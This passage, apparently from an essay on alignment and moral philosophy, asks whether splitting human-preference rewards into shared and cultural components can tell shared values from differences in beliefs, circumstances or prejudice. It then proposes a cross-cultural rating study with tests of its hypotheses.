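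Groups with the same values can still make different choices if their circumstances differ. Suppose a user asks whether to boil tap water before drinking it, and raters in two countries care equally about safety and convenience. Advice to boil the water reduces convenience by 0.5 in both countries. It adds nothing to safety in country A, where the water is safe, and adds 1 in country B, where it is unsafe. The response that recommends boiling therefore has a reward 0.5 lower than the alternative in A and 0.5 higher in B, so 38% of raters in A and 62% in B pick it. A model with a feature for recommending boiling would have a shared weight of zero and large group components.

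Factual beliefs can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Wong's *Descriptive relativism* (1998) gives a relativist's reply to explanations based on circumstances, which is that they may account for some disagreements but not for those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred.

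Some evidence suggests that basic values differ between groups. In 1954, the philosopher Richard Brandt reported differences between the moral attitudes of the Hopi and white Americans that he thought factual beliefs couldn't explain. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have pointed to research on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The researchers attributed this to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to insults, and traced that culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation deterred cattle thieves. Doris and his colleagues argue that ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain the difference in attitudes, but they accept that their conclusion is tentative. Careful reflection might still remove the difference.

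Even a difference in basic values would not establish relativism. A realist could say that one side is mistaken because of self-interest or prejudice. The relativist has to argue that the two sides have no rational way to resolve their disagreement, and that relativism explains this better than scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge. A group component can't show whether a disagreement would persist if both sides were fully informed and thought carefully.

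### Does agreement show that a value is right?

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, see no fallacy in using the Bayesian model of Moral Machine decisions described earlier to summarise a culture's preferences. But if a culture placed less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a self-driving car that followed its preferences would have the same bias. Designers could leave ethnicity out of the dilemmas, as the Moral Machine did, but that is itself an ethical choice, and the result would no longer describe the culture accurately.

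A hierarchical model does not prevent this. Suppose 90% of raters in every country give the survival of minority members a weight of −0.5, and the other 10%, who belong to the minority, give it +0.5. The average is −0.4 in every country and the variance between countries is zero, so the model puts the prejudice in the shared component.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker call the underlying error the naturalistic fallacy: inferring what people ought to do solely from facts about what they do or think. A developer could avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, for example, and some societies have condoned slavery. In their approach, ethical principles need a separate justification, but applying them requires facts about what people want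 and believe.

A realist can say that the prejudiced population is wrong. Realists sometimes cite agreement, such as the present consensus against slavery, in support of their view. But that argument works only if people came to agree for rational reasons, a condition that *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines. Raters' choices don't show whether reasoning, habit or a shared upbringing produced them. Sauer (2019) even uses agreement against realism in *The Argument from Agreement*, arguing that if moral facts existed independently of our minds, we would expect much more disagreement than we find.

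A relativist might avoid approving of the prejudice by arguing that moral truth depends on the fundamental standards of a society's code, not on everything its members believe. If the code requires equal treatment, the prejudice is wrong by that code even if most people don't notice. Relativists can similarly explain the abolition of slavery in the US as people coming to accept the implications of values they already held.

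This reply fails if the prejudice is itself one of the fundamental standards. It also leaves open whose code counts, because members of the minority belong both to the wider society and to communities with their own codes. Averaging raters' weights can't settle either point, because it doesn't separate fundamental standards from other opinions.

### What the split can measure

Splitting the reward is still useful for narrower questions. It can measure how much groups agree on a specific question, such as whether medical answers should mention uncertainty. It can also show where a single reward misrepresents a group. In the earlier example, one group slightly disliked warnings, so the shared reward ranks responses that differ only in their warnings in the wrong order for that group. For a group that liked warnings, but less than average, the shared reward would rank the responses correctly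 but overstate the preference.

A study of what cultures share on a given value could work like this:

1. Before collecting data, state the value, the prompts that raise it, and the τ² below which cultures count as alike.
2. Ask people from each culture to write some of the responses, and let raters write their own when none of the options suits them. Zhang and colleagues did the latter in a pilot with about 200 people per country.
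3. Recruit at least 300 raters in each of 30 cultures, including people who speak no English and people who rarely go online.
4. Assign bilingual raters to one of their languages at random.
5. For a random half of the raters, state the relevant facts in the prompt, such as whether the tap water is safe.

With 20 choices per rater, this would take 180,000 choices, fewer than the 233,319 in Community Alignment. If the variance in weights among people in the same culture were 0.36, the sampling variance of each culture's average weight would be only about 0.002.

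| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cultures have nearly the same average weight | The whole interval for τ² is above the threshold |
| Cultures' average weights differ substantially | The whole interval for τ² is below the threshold |
| Differences come from beliefs or circumstances | Group components stay the same size when the prompt states the facts |
| Differences come from translation | Bilingual raters choose the same way in both languages |
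| Agreement comes from a narrow choice of responses | Cultures still agree when they choose among responses that their own members wrote |
| Agreement comes from similar raters | People who rarely go online agree across cultures as closely as online raters do |

The language test isn't perfect, because bilingual people may be unusual and a language may bring certain values to mind. The first two rows also concern only averages, so the researchers would need the variance within cultures to tell whether individuals agree.

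With a threshold of 0.04, an observed variance of 0.01 across the 30 cultures would put the upper limit for τ² at about 0.02, which would count against substantial differences. An observed variance of 0.10 would put the lower limit at about 0.06, which would count against near-agreement. If the observed variance were 0.05, the interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.09. That range includes the threshold, so the study would need more cultures to decide between the two.
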